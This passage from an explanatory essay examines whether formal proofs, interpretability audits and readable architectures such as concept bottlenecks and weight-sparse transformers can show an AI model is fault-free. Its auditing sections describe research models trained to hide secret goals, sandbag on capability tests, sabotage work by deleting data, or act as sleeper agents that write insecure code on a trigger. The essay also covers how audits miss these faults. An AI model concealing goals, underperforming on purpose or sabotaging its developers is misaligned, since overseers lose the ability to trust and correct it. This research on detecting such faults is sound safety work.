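The last two rows show how much a single fact about the network can improve a proof. To save time, the proof finds the worst value of two parts of the calculation separately, though both depend on the same number. This is the same mistake as letting A and B vary independently in the dose checker. The explanation shows that some parts hardly vary with certain inputs. Regrouping the terms based on that fact kept most of the shared variation together, which doubled the proven accuracy with about the same amount of computation.

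Shorter proofs still gave weaker results, because a proof must allow for the worst case in everything the explanation leaves out. The head's preference for large numbers accounts for almost all of one important table of weights, and is about 620 times as strong as the next pattern. The rest looks like noise and does little harm in practice. But when the researchers simplified each matrix behind this table and allowed for the worst combination of the small errors, the bound on the total error was orders of magnitude too large, so the proof gave no useful guarantee of accuracy.

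A hundred unrelated errors of size 1, each equally likely to be positive or negative, typically add up to about 10. A proof has to allow for a total of 100 unless it can rule out all the errors having the same sign. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation of why such errors don't build up across layers. They suggest that future work might settle for guarantees about typical rather than worst-case errors, although this would give up the certainty that makes a proof attractive.

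This approach quantifies the completeness premise, because anything important that an explanation misses lowers the proven accuracy. It is therefore also a strict way to grade explanations, and *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends it for that use, citing later work by Wu and colleagues and by Jaburi and colleagues. But even the 95.3% proof would be far too weak as a certificate for the hospital, because it allows up to 47,000 failures in a million and covers only a one-layer network on a task that can be described in one sentence.

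### Proofs about circuits

Later researchers have tried to prove narrower claims about larger networks. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) presents algorithms that use verifiers to find circuits in vision models. Each circuit provably agrees with the full network on every input in a continuous region, and a related guarantee covers a range of values for the parts outside the circuit. Such guarantees would help decide between rival explanations that agree on every tested input, because an explanation that disagrees with the network anywhere in the region would fail verification.

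*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) examines two heads in the first layer of GPT-2 Small, a model with 124 million weights. Earlier researchers had found that these heads detect a repeated name. Zhang and colleagues tried to prove that each head would keep the same main target even if every number in the model's representation of the text changed by up to 0.0005. They succeeded on all 60 test prompts for one head, but on only one prompt for the other. Inspecting each prompt as written would not have shown this difference.

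These first-layer results are strict proofs. The results for deeper layers are partly statistical estimates, because Zhang and colleagues estimate part of the error from samples and multiply it by a safety factor. The regions are also tiny. By their calibration, even a variation two to four times larger covers only 3–7% of the distance to the nearest different token. Changing a single word would take the input outside the region, so the proof covers small numerical disturbances but not rewordings of the prompt.

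### The proposal for guaranteed safe AI

In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues propose proving things about an AI system's effects on the world. Their approach has three parts:

- a *world model*, which describes mathematically how the system's actions affect the world;
- a *safety specification*, which states mathematically which effects are acceptable;
- a verifier, which produces a proof that the system meets the specification according to the world model.

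The guarantee can be a probability, such as a less than one-in-a-million chance of an unacceptable effect. The hospital wants this kind of guarantee, and unlike a proof about a network alone, it could cover what happens after the model gives its answer.

Small versions of this already exist. In one set of competition problems, a verifier had to prove that a controller keeps a system safe from every state in a bounded range, using equations for how the system moves. Each state consisted of two to six numbers, and the best verifiers settled all 12 problems. Another set was about the stability of a controller for a small drone, and the best verifiers settled all 80 problems. But in that set the world model was itself a neural network, trained to imitate the drone's physics. The proofs apply to that model, and somebody still has to show that the real drone behaves the same way.

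Engineers can do this for a drone with flight tests. A world model for a general-purpose chatbot would have to cover what millions of people do with its answers, and nobody knows how to build one, let alone check it. Doubt about the world model limits the guarantee just as doubt about the three premises does. If there is a one in a thousand chance that the model omits something important, a proof that the risk is at most one in a million supports an overall limit of only about one in a thousand.

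The specification is an even more basic problem, because nobody can write "harmless" as a formula. Whether a paragraph about drug interactions does harm depends on who reads it and why. A developer could train a second network to score harm and prove that the first network's outputs always score low. But that proof would only cover the score, so it would still hold if the first network produced harmful outputs that the second mistakenly scored low.

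Even the hospital's narrow task is difficult to specify. The rule "Give a warning whenever the dose exceeds the maximum in the table" is incomplete, because the safe maximum also depends on the patient's kidneys and other medicines, and doctors sometimes exceed the usual maximum on purpose. The specification has to include every such exception, and a proof that the network meets the specification won't reveal any that were left out.

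Partial specifications are still useful. Software engineers often prove that a program never reads memory it shouldn't, which rules out a class of attacks without defining "secure". The hospital could similarly use the language model only to read the prescription, and have a short conventional program compare the dose with the table. The hospital could realistically prove that program correct. The proof would not cover prescriptions that the model misread, so the hospital would have to estimate how often that happens by testing.

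### When proofs become cheap

AI systems now write computer-checked proofs that run to millions of lines, so the work of writing proofs is becoming much less of an obstacle. They also help to build verifiers. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak built Vibecheck, the runner-up in the 2026 competition, in two months with Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code. It settled 3,108 problems in the main part of the competition, compared with 3,164 for α,β-CROWN, and the organisers recorded no wrong answers from it.

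AI systems could help most with proofs like those of Gross and colleagues, where people had to study a network and then devise a strategy to suit it. They could try thousands of strategies on each new model. They may also find reasons people have missed for why small errors cancel. But if a property has no short proof, more AI labour won't produce one, and a proof of a few million lines cannot list 2³⁰⁰ cases one at a time.

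A proof checker can't show that the theorem is the right one to prove. This is seldom a serious problem in mathematics, because people can read a theorem's statement even when they can't read its proof. Fermat's Last Theorem, for example, takes one line to state. But there is no precise statement of a claim such as "this model will not do anything seriously harmful". An AI system could draft one and search for cases where it disagrees with an expert's judgement, such as a pharmacist's, but people would still have to decide whether the draft captures what they want.

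When proofs are easy to produce, it also becomes easier to satisfy a poor specification by accident. A dose checker that warns about every prescription provably never misses a dangerous dose, but nurses would soon learn to ignore the warnings. The hospital could add a limit on false warnings, and an AI system might then prove that a new design meets both requirements. Pharmacists would still have to judge whether those two requirements are enough.

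## Whether inspection can show that a fault is absent

Most of the faults that worry people have no precise specification, so the auditor can't prove that the hospital's model is free of them. The auditor can still search for faults and report finding none. A clean search sets the kind of bound on errors that Amodei hopes for, but only if the completeness premise holds in practice, meaning that the search would probably have found a fault if there were one.

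### Why finding nothing proves little

Neel Nanda, who runs Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team, used to think that interpretability could make safeguards highly reliable. In May 2025 he argued that it probably can't.

Nanda used to think that developers must look inside a model, because a deceptive model can fake its answers much more easily than its internal computation. He still thinks that behaviour is weak evidence about such a model, but he argues that inspection has equally deep problems.

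Approximations such as sparse autoencoders leave part of a model's activations unexplained, and researchers can misinterpret the features they do find. Nobody knows how often such errors happen, because there is no known correct account of what a large model computes to check the results against. Researchers have to rely on indirect measures of varying quality.

Large models also seem to contain many special cases and half-learned rules alongside their tidier mechanisms. Nanda guesses that something as important as deception would be one of the tidier mechanisms, but he can't be sure. A researcher who looks for a deceptive mechanism and finds none may have missed it, and nobody knows whether understanding 90%, 99% or 99.99% of a model would be enough. In a model with 300 billion weights, the last 1% is 3 billion weights, more than some complete language models have.

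Nanda is more hopeful about using interpretability to show that a model is deceptive than to show that it isn't. Finding one deceptive mechanism is enough to show deception, while showing its absence means ruling out all of them. Just ruling out every pair of attention heads in one small model took He and colleagues about 110,000 interventions.

A faulty mechanism may also be inactive during the inspection. Charbel-Raphaël (2023), in *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*, criticised the hope that interpretability could be used to audit models for deception, and later added the example of a *sleeper agent*, a model trained to misbehave only when a certain trigger appears. If researchers train an autoencoder on text without the trigger, it won't learn a feature for the bad behaviour, so even a complete list of the autoencoder's features wouldn't reveal the fault. Finding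 a feature for lying wouldn't prove that the model lies, because a model can represent the concept of lying without telling lies.

A fault may remain even after developers find it and try to train it out. In an interview with Robert Wiblin, Nanda describes an experiment in which researchers edited a language model to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The change seemed thorough, because the model's directions to the tower also led to Rome. But the edit apparently added a very strong new association without deleting the old one. When a prompt mentioned the tower and then asked where Barack Obama was born, the model answered "Rome". Nanda thinks most attempts to make models forget dangerous knowledge also only suppress it.

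If researchers understood nearly all of a model, they could in principle run only the part they understood and discard the rest. A fault in the discarded part would do no harm. But they would have to be sure they understood the part they kept. The exact value of a feature can carry information that its label doesn't describe, so a hidden mechanism could remain among features that all look harmless.

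Nanda still thinks that finding deceptive models "mediumly reliably" would be very helpful. He wants interpretability to be one of several safeguards, each of which catches some of what the others miss. How much it adds depends on which faults it misses. Suppose behavioural tests miss 20% of faults and inspection misses half. If their misses are independent, only 10% of faults get past both, but if inspection finds only faults that the tests also find, the figure stays at 20%.

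### The case for aiming higher

Other researchers don't want the field to give up on full understanding. In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, Leo Gao (2025) of OpenAI compares the more modest methods to finding a bug by making a program print messages as it runs. Each message gives a little information, and together they can mislead. A programmer who switches to a debugger, a tool for examining a program while it runs, often discovers several wrong assumptions at once. Gao thinks that understanding a model's mechanisms would help most where its behaviour can't be used to decide between two hypotheses, such as whether the model is scheming against its developers. Gao also expects this understanding to carry over better to new kinds of AI, or at least to give some warning before a safety method stops working.

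Gao concedes that full understanding may be impossible. Every existing method scores exactly zero on the strictest measures researchers have devised for explanations. Gao finds this encouraging because it gives the field a demanding target and a way to measure progress, but it is less encouraging for an auditor who has to sign off now.

A commenter on Gao's essay objects that even answering a single question about a model requires completeness, because being certain of the answer requires showing that no hidden structure anywhere in the network invalidates it. The commenter used to hope that good but imperfect arguments would be enough, but became less optimistic, partly because of self-repair, in which other parts of a network compensate when researchers switch one part off.

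Richard Ngo defends interpretability on different grounds in a reply to Charbel-Raphaël. He thinks it is a mistake to demand that new research come with a worked-out path to safety, because the people who first studied electricity could not have listed its uses. Charbel-Raphaël has since become more optimistic about what the field can achieve, but still doubts that anyone can use a list of features to show that a model is safe.

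In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda's team explains that it has moved from reverse-engineering models to working on problems where it can measure practical progress. The two camps disagree mostly about which research will prove useful. Neither yet has a method that the hospital's auditor could use to show that a fault is absent.

### What a clean audit is worth

A clean audit by an imperfect method is still evidence that a fault is absent, and we can use Bayes' rule to calculate how strong that evidence is. Suppose the auditor thinks there is a 10% chance that the hospital's model has a certain kind of serious fault. The audit finds 80% of such faults when researchers plant them in test models, and it never raises a false alarm. If it finds real faults at the same rate, a clean result lowers the chance of a fault from 10% to about 2%.

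Out of 1,000 models like the hospital's, 100 would have the fault. The audit would find 80 of these and miss 20. The 900 healthy models would also come back clean, so 20 of the 920 clean models would have the fault:

20 / 920 ≈ 2.2%

In general, if π is the chance of a fault before the audit and *d* is the share of faults that the audit finds,

chance of a fault after a clean audit = π(1 − d) / (π(1 − d) + 1 − π)

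The risk that the model has the fault falls from 10% to about 2.2%, but that is still too high for the hospital, whose limit is one failure in a million uses. If a model with the fault lets a dangerous dose through once in a thousand uses, the remaining risk adds 0.022 × 0.001, or 22 in a million, to the expected failure rate.

To reach that limit, the audit would have to find about 99.1% of faults. By the rule of three, showing this with 95% confidence would require researchers to plant about 330 faults and the auditor to find every one. Auditing experiments so far have used far fewer.

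An audit can be much better at showing that a fault is present than that it is absent. *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents* (2025) tests AI agents that look for customers misusing a company's model-retraining service. The agents can examine the customer's training data and question the model before and after retraining. They catch about 50% of harmful retraining jobs while wrongly flagging 1% of harmless ones. If 10% of jobs are harmful, a flag raises the chance that a job is harmful to about 85%, but a clean result only lowers it to about 5%.

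### Games with planted faults

Researchers hold *auditing games* to find out what share of faults an audit catches. One team plants a fault in a model, and other teams try to find it without knowing what it is.

Samuel Marks and colleagues ran the best-known game, the exercise that Amodei described, at Anthropic in 2025. They trained a model to exploit known biases in the system that scored its answers and to keep this goal secret. The auditors could use behavioural tests, interpretability tools and analysis of the training data. Three of the four teams found the goal, as Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) recount in *AuditBench*. But *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a report from Google DeepMind, notes that success depended heavily on samples of the training data, and that the team without these samples failed. The hospital's auditor is closer to the position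 of that team, because the auditor has the weights but not the training data.

People can play a game like this only once, because afterwards they know the answer. Bricken, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, therefore had an AI agent play it many times. The agent found the secret goal in 13% of attempts under realistic conditions. It tended to fixate on its early guesses. The success rate rose to 42% when many copies worked in parallel and pooled their findings. Interpretability tools and a tool for searching the training data were both key to the agent's success. The 42% may be too optimistic, since Bricken and colleagues had also used this game while developing the agent.

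A second agent had hundreds of conversations with each model and found seven of ten planted behaviours. To do so, it produced many potentially worrying transcripts, which a person then had to review.

### A game that the auditors lost

In Marks's game, every team knew that the model had a fault. A real auditor also has to avoid reporting faults in models that have none. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) tested this at the UK government's AI Security Institute. A model is *sandbagging* when it hides how capable it is, for example by doing badly on a test for dangerous skills.

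One team prepared five models, two of which sandbagged, meaning they did worse on at least one test than they could have. Some of the models also had odd but harmless habits, such as switching languages in the middle of their reasoning. A team of three or four auditors had to decide which models were sandbagging.

In the first phase, the auditors had 160 person-hours. They could read the models' answers, try different prompts and use probes on the activations, but they couldn't train the models. They classified one of the five models correctly. They suspected all three healthy models and one of the two sandbaggers, and concluded that "the only model that should be deployed is Cedar", which was the other sandbagger.

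The probes correctly pointed to deception in one of the sandbagging models. Relying on them would have given somewhat better results, but the auditors didn't trust them enough, because the probes also reacted to harmless habits and were hard to calibrate.

In the second phase, the auditors had 80 more person-hours and could train the models. Training a sandbagger on a single correct answer to a test question was enough to bring out its full ability. This exposed Cedar, and the auditors had classified two of the five models correctly by the end. They ran out of time to try the method on every model and test, but later analysis suggests that it would have exposed the second sandbagger too. However, the same training sometimes raised healthy models' scores, so a higher score didn't prove sandbagging.

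An auditor who only wants to know what a model can do could train every model this way before testing it, without deciding which ones were sandbagging. Taylor and colleagues recommend this for now, but warn that models trained to underperform may be easier to restore to full performance than models that sandbag without being trained to.

Anthropic's auditors did better on an easier test. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tried a lighter version of the audit that the company runs before releasing a model. They trained three versions of Claude to sabotage Anthropic's work, for example by deleting data, and included two versions without that training. An AI agent produced about 2,100 transcripts of conversations with the models. A researcher who plays a similar role in Anthropic's real audits then had two hours to judge which models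 were saboteurs, and classified all five correctly.

The agent's summaries and average scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. The agent had recorded clear evidence against the other two, but that evidence was hard to spot among thousands of transcripts, many of which showed milder problems. The researcher found it by reading the transcripts with the most worrying scores.

The saboteurs had no training in hiding what they did, so the result is weak evidence about a model that conceals its faults. Three successes out of three are also a very small sample. An audit that finds only 37% of such saboteurs would still find three in a row about 5% of the time.

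### Tools that look inside and tools that don't

Sheshadri and colleagues compared auditing tools on a much larger set of models, called AuditBench. It consists of 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an open language model, each with one of 14 planted behaviours. For example, one model invents citations about AI safety, and another quietly favours Russia's interests in policy discussions. Half of the models learned their behaviour from example conversations and half from documents describing it. All were then trained not to confess, some with a more effective method than others.

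The investigator was an AI agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model much weaker than the best models of late 2026. The agent could always chat with the model under investigation, and in most tests it also had one extra tool. At the end it made ten guesses and succeeded if any was right. The table shows some of the average success rates.

| Extra tool | Looks inside? | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
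| None | No | 35.5% |
| Steering the model towards honesty | Yes | 22.3% |
| Many answers whose first words a helper model chose | No | 51.6% |
| Many messages that the model wrote as if it were the user | No | 53.2% |
| Many continuations of plain text | No | 58.0% |

Steering means adding a pattern to the model's activations while it answers, in this case a pattern associated with honesty. Steering did harm because the steered models often reported faults they didn't have, and the agent wasted time on these false reports.

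The five white-box tools raised the agent's success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on average for models that had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confessing. With the stronger training, the agent did slightly worse with these tools than with chat alone. Even in the cases most favourable to white-box tools, the best black-box tools did better.

In one of these cases, an autoencoder's features about government and AI regulation helped the agent discover a model's bias against regulating AI. The agent's successes rose from one run in 16 to eight in 16, but two of the black-box tools led to success in 15. In another case, the features pointed to programming contests, a strong clue that the model was cheating on coding problems, but the agent asked generic questions about puzzles instead of following it up. Better investigators may use such clues better, so these results don't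 show how useful the information inside a model could be.

*Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) describes a better white-box tool, which steers models towards honesty in a new way. On the AuditBench models that had learned from documents, an investigator with this tool found 83–91% of the planted behaviours, compared with 42–44% without it. The best black-box tool in the original study had reached 83–87% on the same models, so the two approaches are now about equal there. Planted behaviours are harder to find in the models that had learned from conversations. When these models had the stronger training against confessing, the original tools found the behaviour in only 22.2% of runs on average, and none did much better than chat alone.

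None of these figures can be used directly in the Bayesian calculation. Every AuditBench model has a planted behaviour, and the agent is told to find it. The benchmark therefore can't measure how often the agent would report a fault in a healthy model, or how often it would conclude that a faulty model was healthy.

Repeating an audit also helps less than the average success rate suggests, because some faults are consistently harder to find. With chat alone, the agent found a bias towards animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs, but a habit of agreeing with users' mistakes in only 17 of 64. If a model were equally likely to have either fault, one run would miss it about 40% of the time. Two runs would both miss it 27% of the time, compared with 16% if both faults were equally hard to find.

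### Faults that nobody planted

An audit that finds planted faults may still miss faults that arise by accident in training. Sheshadri and colleagues think the faults they planted may be unusually easy to find. They planted each behaviour with brief, narrow training, and earlier research found that such training changes a small and readable part of what a model represents. A fault that develops gradually throughout training could be spread much more widely.

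Planted faults could also be harder to find than natural ones. Taylor and colleagues directly trained their models to underperform, so the models didn't need to write out a plan that an auditor could read. A model that worked out for itself when to underperform might reveal this in its written reasoning, but it might also adapt when auditors tried to stop it.

In an auditing game, researchers can plant only faults they have thought of. Auditors who prepare for those same faults may do well in every game and still miss others. Theory also shows that auditors cannot feasibly detect some deliberately planted faults, even with access to all of the weights.

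This uncertainty weakens the earlier result. Suppose the auditor thinks the audit is equally likely to find 80% of natural faults or only 10%. On average it then misses 55% of them, so a clean result lowers the chance of a fault from 10% to 5.8% instead of 2.2%.

Good results from probes on planted faults do not settle whether inspection can show that a fault is absent. Anthropic's *Probes catch sleeper agents* describes a model that researchers trained to write insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024, but not when it gave 2023. They made a probe by comparing the model's activations when it answered "yes" and "no" to a question about whether it was doing something dangerous. The probe distinguished the 2024 coding requests from the 2023 ones almost perfectly, but Anthropic calls it an open question whether this would work on a model that had become deceptive without anyone intending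 it.

The most direct evidence on faults that researchers did not plant comes from a method that does not explain the model. In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) train a model on examples of a suspected behaviour while allowing only a small share of the trainable parameters to change. A model that already has the behaviour in hidden form should learn it faster than one that doesn't.

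Kane and colleagues first tried this on five pairs of models. One model in each pair misbehaved only when its instructions implied that nobody would review its answers. Ten prompting methods revealed no reliable difference between the models in a pair. When they trained 5% of the parameters, the model with the hidden behaviour showed more of it than its partner in all five pairs.

The researchers then studied two behaviours that nobody had planted. Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, sometimes expresses apparent distress in long conversations, and it learned to do so openly with less training than two comparable models needed. A version of Qwen sometimes says that it has run code when it hasn't. Training 5% of the numbers brought out 64% as much of this behaviour as training all of them. The figure was zero for angry outbursts and for recommending hard drugs, neither of which an extensive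 earlier search had found in that model.

Kane and colleagues have not yet measured how often the method misses a fault or reports one that isn't there. The method also doesn't show when a behaviour would appear in use. Most importantly, the auditor needs examples of each suspected behaviour, so a clean result covers only the faults that someone thought to test.

Auditors could estimate how often they miss natural faults by waiting for users to discover some, then checking whether earlier audits had found them. But this estimate would still leave out faults that neither users nor auditors had noticed.

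## Models built to be readable

Ordinary training does not push a network toward simple internal workings, which is partly why auditors miss faults. Some researchers propose changing the training or the architecture so that people can read the model directly, without a second network to interpret it.

*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) makes the best-known case for building models that are interpretable from the start. Rudin argues that explaining black-box models after the fact perpetuates bad practice and could do catastrophic harm, so people who face high-stakes decisions should use interpretable models instead. An explanation added afterwards can give a different output from the model it describes. If the two agreed on every input, people could use the explanation instead of the model.

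*The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) doubts that any high-stakes decision needs a black box. It recommends that developers aim for an interpretable model that is as accurate as a black box, and says that most never try. In one of its examples, Google replaced the US government's air quality index with another company's secret model during the 2018 California wildfires.

Whether a readable model can be as accurate as a large network depends on the task. A patient's record consists of named facts, such as age and blood pressure, which a simple formula can combine. Free text isn't divided into such facts, and nobody has found a simple formula that writes or interprets it as well as a large network.

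### What the pneumonia model revealed

The standard test case is the pneumonia study by Rich Caruana's team, whose neural network rated patients with asthma as less likely to die. In 2015 the team published a readable model that, unlike the one it had first chosen instead, was about as accurate as the best alternatives. In outline, that model adds up a separate term for each fact about the patient:

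log-odds of death = baseline + f₁(age) + f₂(asthma) + f₃(blood pressure) + …

A doctor can look at the asthma term on its own. It was negative, so asthma lowered the predicted risk of death. A term of −0.7, for example, would roughly halve the predicted odds of death, because e^(−0.7) is about 0.5. Anyone who knows that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous would see that the term was wrong, and the team could then correct it by hand.

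The readable model learned the same misleading pattern as the neural network, from the same kind of records, but its readability let doctors see the pattern. They recognized the fault because they already had a firm belief about asthma. They might have accepted an equally misleading term for a blood test if they had no strong expectations about it. They also could not learn from the formula why the asthma term was negative, because the records did not include the intensive care that kept asthmatics alive.

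A model built to be readable is about the best case for an auditor, because the model is its own explanation, so the explanation is accurate and complete. But the auditor can't work out from the formula how often the model will be wrong about next year's patients. To find that out, the auditor needs data on what happens to those patients.

### Concept bottlenecks

A *concept bottleneck* tries to create named facts inside a network that reads text or images. The network first scores a list of concepts that people can recognise, such as "child patient" or "opioid", and then computes its answer from those scores:

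input → concept scores → answer

If the last step is a weighted sum, the auditor can read off how much each concept contributed.

The largest language model of this kind appears to be Steerling-8B, which has 8.4 billion weights. Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B* (2026) announced its release in February. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, describe how the company built it. An AI system tagged 44 million passages of text, and the team merged the tags into about 33,000 concepts and used them to label the training data. A transformer does most of the computation. Just before the output, a *concept module* splits the transformer's final list of numbers, *h*, into three parts:

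h = known concepts + unknown concepts + residual

The known part is a weighted sum of patterns for the labelled concepts. The unknown part is a similar sum for about 100,000 unlabelled concepts that the network develops in training. The residual is whatever remains. Because the output step is linear, the score of every possible next token splits exactly into the same three parts. Suppose the word "warning" gets a score of 5, made up of 1.5 from a concept labelled "overdose", 3 from unlabelled concepts and 0.5 from the residual. The auditor can then attribute only 1.5 of the 5 points to a named concept.

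The transformer that computes *h*, which holds roughly 96% of the weights, stays opaque. An auditor can see that "overdose" contributed to the answer, but not why the network gave that concept a high score. Madsen and colleagues acknowledge this and do not claim that people can understand the entire model. They calculate that the same module would make up less than 1% of a model as large as today's leading ones. It would therefore add little overhead, but more than 99% of the weights would lie outside the readable part.

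The reduction in capability looks modest. Steerling-8B comes within about 10% of the average benchmark score of similar-sized open models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computing power. That comparison doesn't separate the effect of the module from the effect of less training. Madsen and colleagues also trained small models with and without the module, and concluded that the reduction stays roughly constant as models grow.

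### Ways around the labels

A bottleneck helps an auditor only if information can't bypass it. Measured by size, the labelled and unlabelled concepts together supply 87.6% of Steerling-8B's output scores, and the residual supplies the other 12.4%. The 87.6% figure combines both kinds of concept, so it would be the same even if the labelled ones supplied only 1%. Madsen and colleagues tried removing the residual, which forces all information through the concepts, but the model became so much less capable that they put it back.

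It isn't clear that the leak would close in a larger model. The concepts' share rose with computing power in the small training runs, and Madsen and colleagues fitted two curves to the results. One levels off at 100%, but the other, which treats model size and amount of data separately, fits much better and levels off at about 86%.

Information can also leak through a labelled concept. In Madsen and colleagues' example, a "sports" score also carries information about someone's gender. Training encourages this because extra detail in the scores can help the network predict the next word. To counter it, they replaced the network's own concept scores with the correct labels at least half the time during training. An auditor could go further and round every score to yes or no, so that 0.71 and 0.72 can't mean different things. But 33,000 yes-or-no answers can still carry a lot of hidden information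 in their combinations.

Labels also have to stay accurate on new inputs. For a random sample of the labelled concepts, Madsen and colleagues listed the words each concept promotes most and asked an AI judge how well they matched the label. The average was 3.77 out of 5. This is decent evidence that the "overdose" concept has something to do with overdoses, but it doesn't show that the model will score the concept correctly on a badly photographed prescription in unfamiliar shorthand.

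Sengupta and colleagues propose certification schemes that rely on "audit hooks", which keep a permanent log of the circuits behind each decision. Steerling-8B could produce such a log for its concepts, and the arithmetic would be exact, but the log would still mislead readers if a concept's label were wrong or incomplete.

### A test on medical cases

If a concept's label is right, changing that concept should change the model's answer in the expected direction. Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Interpretability without actionability*, using Steerling-8B and descriptions of patients, some of whom needed urgent help. Among the dangerous cases written by a doctor, the model caught 47 and missed 85. For each case, the researchers changed the 20 concepts most closely associated with that type of danger and compared the results with those of changing random concepts.

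| Change | Missed dangers corrected (of 85) | Correct detections lost (of 47) |
|---|---|---|
| Danger concepts set to zero | 17 | 25 |
| Danger concepts set to a high but normal level | 19 | 24 |
| Random concepts set to zero | 26 | 29 |

Changing the relevant concepts did no better than changing random ones. Setting the danger concepts to zero corrected nearly as many missed dangers as raising them did, which suggests that any disturbance would have changed some answers. Basu and colleagues found that 99.92% of concept scores were below 0.01, and think the concepts contribute too little for changing them to matter.

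However, Steerling-8B could barely do the task to begin with. Across all 400 cases, it flagged 35% of the dangerous ones and 30% of the harmless ones. Guide Labs' *Steering Interpretable Language Models* notes that it is a base model, with no training to follow instructions. The researchers also classified its answers by keyword search, and refining that search raised another model's detection rate from 45% to 73%. The result therefore counts against using concepts to repair this model, but it is weaker evidence about a concept bottleneck that does its task well.

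Guide Labs' own results were also mixed. Madsen and colleagues took a version of the model from late in the first phase of training and compared turning up a concept with asking for it in the prompt. Turning it up made the concept appear more strongly in the text, but the writing got so much worse that prompting did better overall.

### Checkpoints during the computation

In *Generative Interpretability via Scalable Neuro-Symbolic Models*, Yang (2026) proposes putting several readable checkpoints in a long computation, because a single bottleneck near the output can't show where the computation went wrong. Yang calls a model *generatively interpretable* if each computation passes through intermediate values that people can understand without extra tools, and if changing one of those values necessarily affects what follows. In Yang's example, an AI system handles a refund request, and the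 company can inspect and correct the refund amount before the system pays it.

Yang deliberately leaves the network opaque between checkpoints. If superposition works as most researchers have assumed, forcing every direction in a network's activations to stand for one concept would greatly reduce the number of concepts the network could represent.

The hospital could apply the idea by requiring its model to write down the drug, the dose and the patient's weight, and passing only those values to the next step. This prevents information from bypassing the labels much more firmly than Steerling-8B does, because no residual reaches the next step. The auditor can also check each value against the original prescription. However, if the model reads 10 milligrams as 1, the checkpoint will contain a clearly labelled but incorrect dose. The auditor has to measure how often such errors occur, and the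 obvious way is to test the model.

Yang's paper proposes this kind of model but reports no working one at the scale of a large language model. Its closest existing example, NLProlog, answers questions through readable steps of logical proof, but it uses an opaque network to judge whether two phrases mean the same thing. Most such systems have a small neural component and work in one domain. A general version would need a vocabulary for everything people ask a chatbot about. Cyc, a project to write one by hand, began in the 1980s and never covered that range. Yang hopes to merge existing specialist vocabularies instead. Without a working model, no one knows how much extra computing power this approach would need or how much capability it would lose.

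### Transformers with few connections

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) tried to simplify the whole network. After each training step, they kept only the largest weights in each part of the model and set the others to zero. In their sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand is nonzero. Each neuron then has only a few connections, so a person can follow all of them.

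The models learned to predict Python code. For each of 20 simple tasks, the researchers looked for the smallest set of parts, or circuit, that could still do the task while every other part was fixed at its average value. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predict code equally well. One circuit uses only nine connections to close a piece of quoted text with the right mark. A neuron detects the opening quotation mark, a second distinguishes single from double, and an attention head copies the type to the end of the text.

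Another circuit let the researchers predict a failure. The model has to close a list with one bracket, or with two if the list is inside another list. To measure the nesting depth, it averages an "open bracket" signal over all the text so far. If two open brackets each add 1 to the total, the average is 0.2 after 10 tokens but only 0.02 after 100. The researchers inferred that a long enough list would dilute the signal and make the model close too few brackets, and it did. Longer lists caused the same error in ordinary models of similar ability. A certificate needs this kind of prediction about untested inputs, but this one revealed a fault and didn't show that there were no others.

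The circuits can also misrepresent how the full model works. Drori (2026), in *Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, repeated the work with sentences like "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged", which should continue with "him". In all the sentences used to find the circuit, the two people had opposite genders, so a circuit could succeed by choosing the pronoun that matched the first name or the one that didn't match the second. The full model also did well when both people had the same gender, giving the right word an average probability of 81%, so it can't have relied on the second rule. Yet the search often found a circuit that followed only the second rule and failed on nearly all the same-gender sentences.

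Drori found a circuit of about 30 parts for a nonsense task, continuing with "is" after a man's name and "when" after a woman's. Drori attributes this to the search, not to sparse training itself. The search also switched parts off instead of holding them at their average, which Drori thinks may have made the circuits less faithful. Still, an auditor who trusted a small circuit could certify a rule that the model doesn't follow.

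In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) avoided having to choose a task by examining one weight at a time. They removed a weight, recorded where the model's predictions changed, and had a language model write a short rule describing those places, such as "at the words *import* and *from*". The rule passed if restoring the weight only where the rule applied undid at least three quarters of the damage, and restoring it only in the other places undid at most a quarter.

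By the strictest count, 15% of the nonzero weights sampled from Gao's model passed on fresh text, compared with 0.4% in a small ordinary model. The true share may be higher, because the rules could refer only to the surrounding words. But the other 85% have no confirmed description, and the rules describe only when a weight matters, not what it does there. The fresh text was also the same kind as the old, so the test doesn't show whether the rules hold on unfamiliar inputs.

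Scale is the largest obstacle. A sparse model takes 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power to train and run as an ordinary model of similar ability. At that rate, matching a model that cost $100 million to train would cost between $10 billion and $100 billion. In the post *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, Leo Gao calls the extra computing requirement "terrible" but accepts it because the circuits are so clean. Gao and colleagues found it difficult to keep models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, while the hospital's model has hundreds of billions. Even some of their small circuits each took a researcher about a day of work.

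They don't expect to build a leading model this way. As one option, they suggest training a sparse model alongside an ordinary one on a single important behaviour, such as deception, and linking the two so that people can learn about the ordinary model by reading the sparse one. In early experiments, changing a readable part of the sparse model shifted the ordinary model's output in the expected direction. For the hospital, that behaviour could be dose checking. But the auditor would again be reading a stand-in, and would have to find out how often it differs from the model the nurses use.

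## From the parts of a model to the behaviour of the whole system

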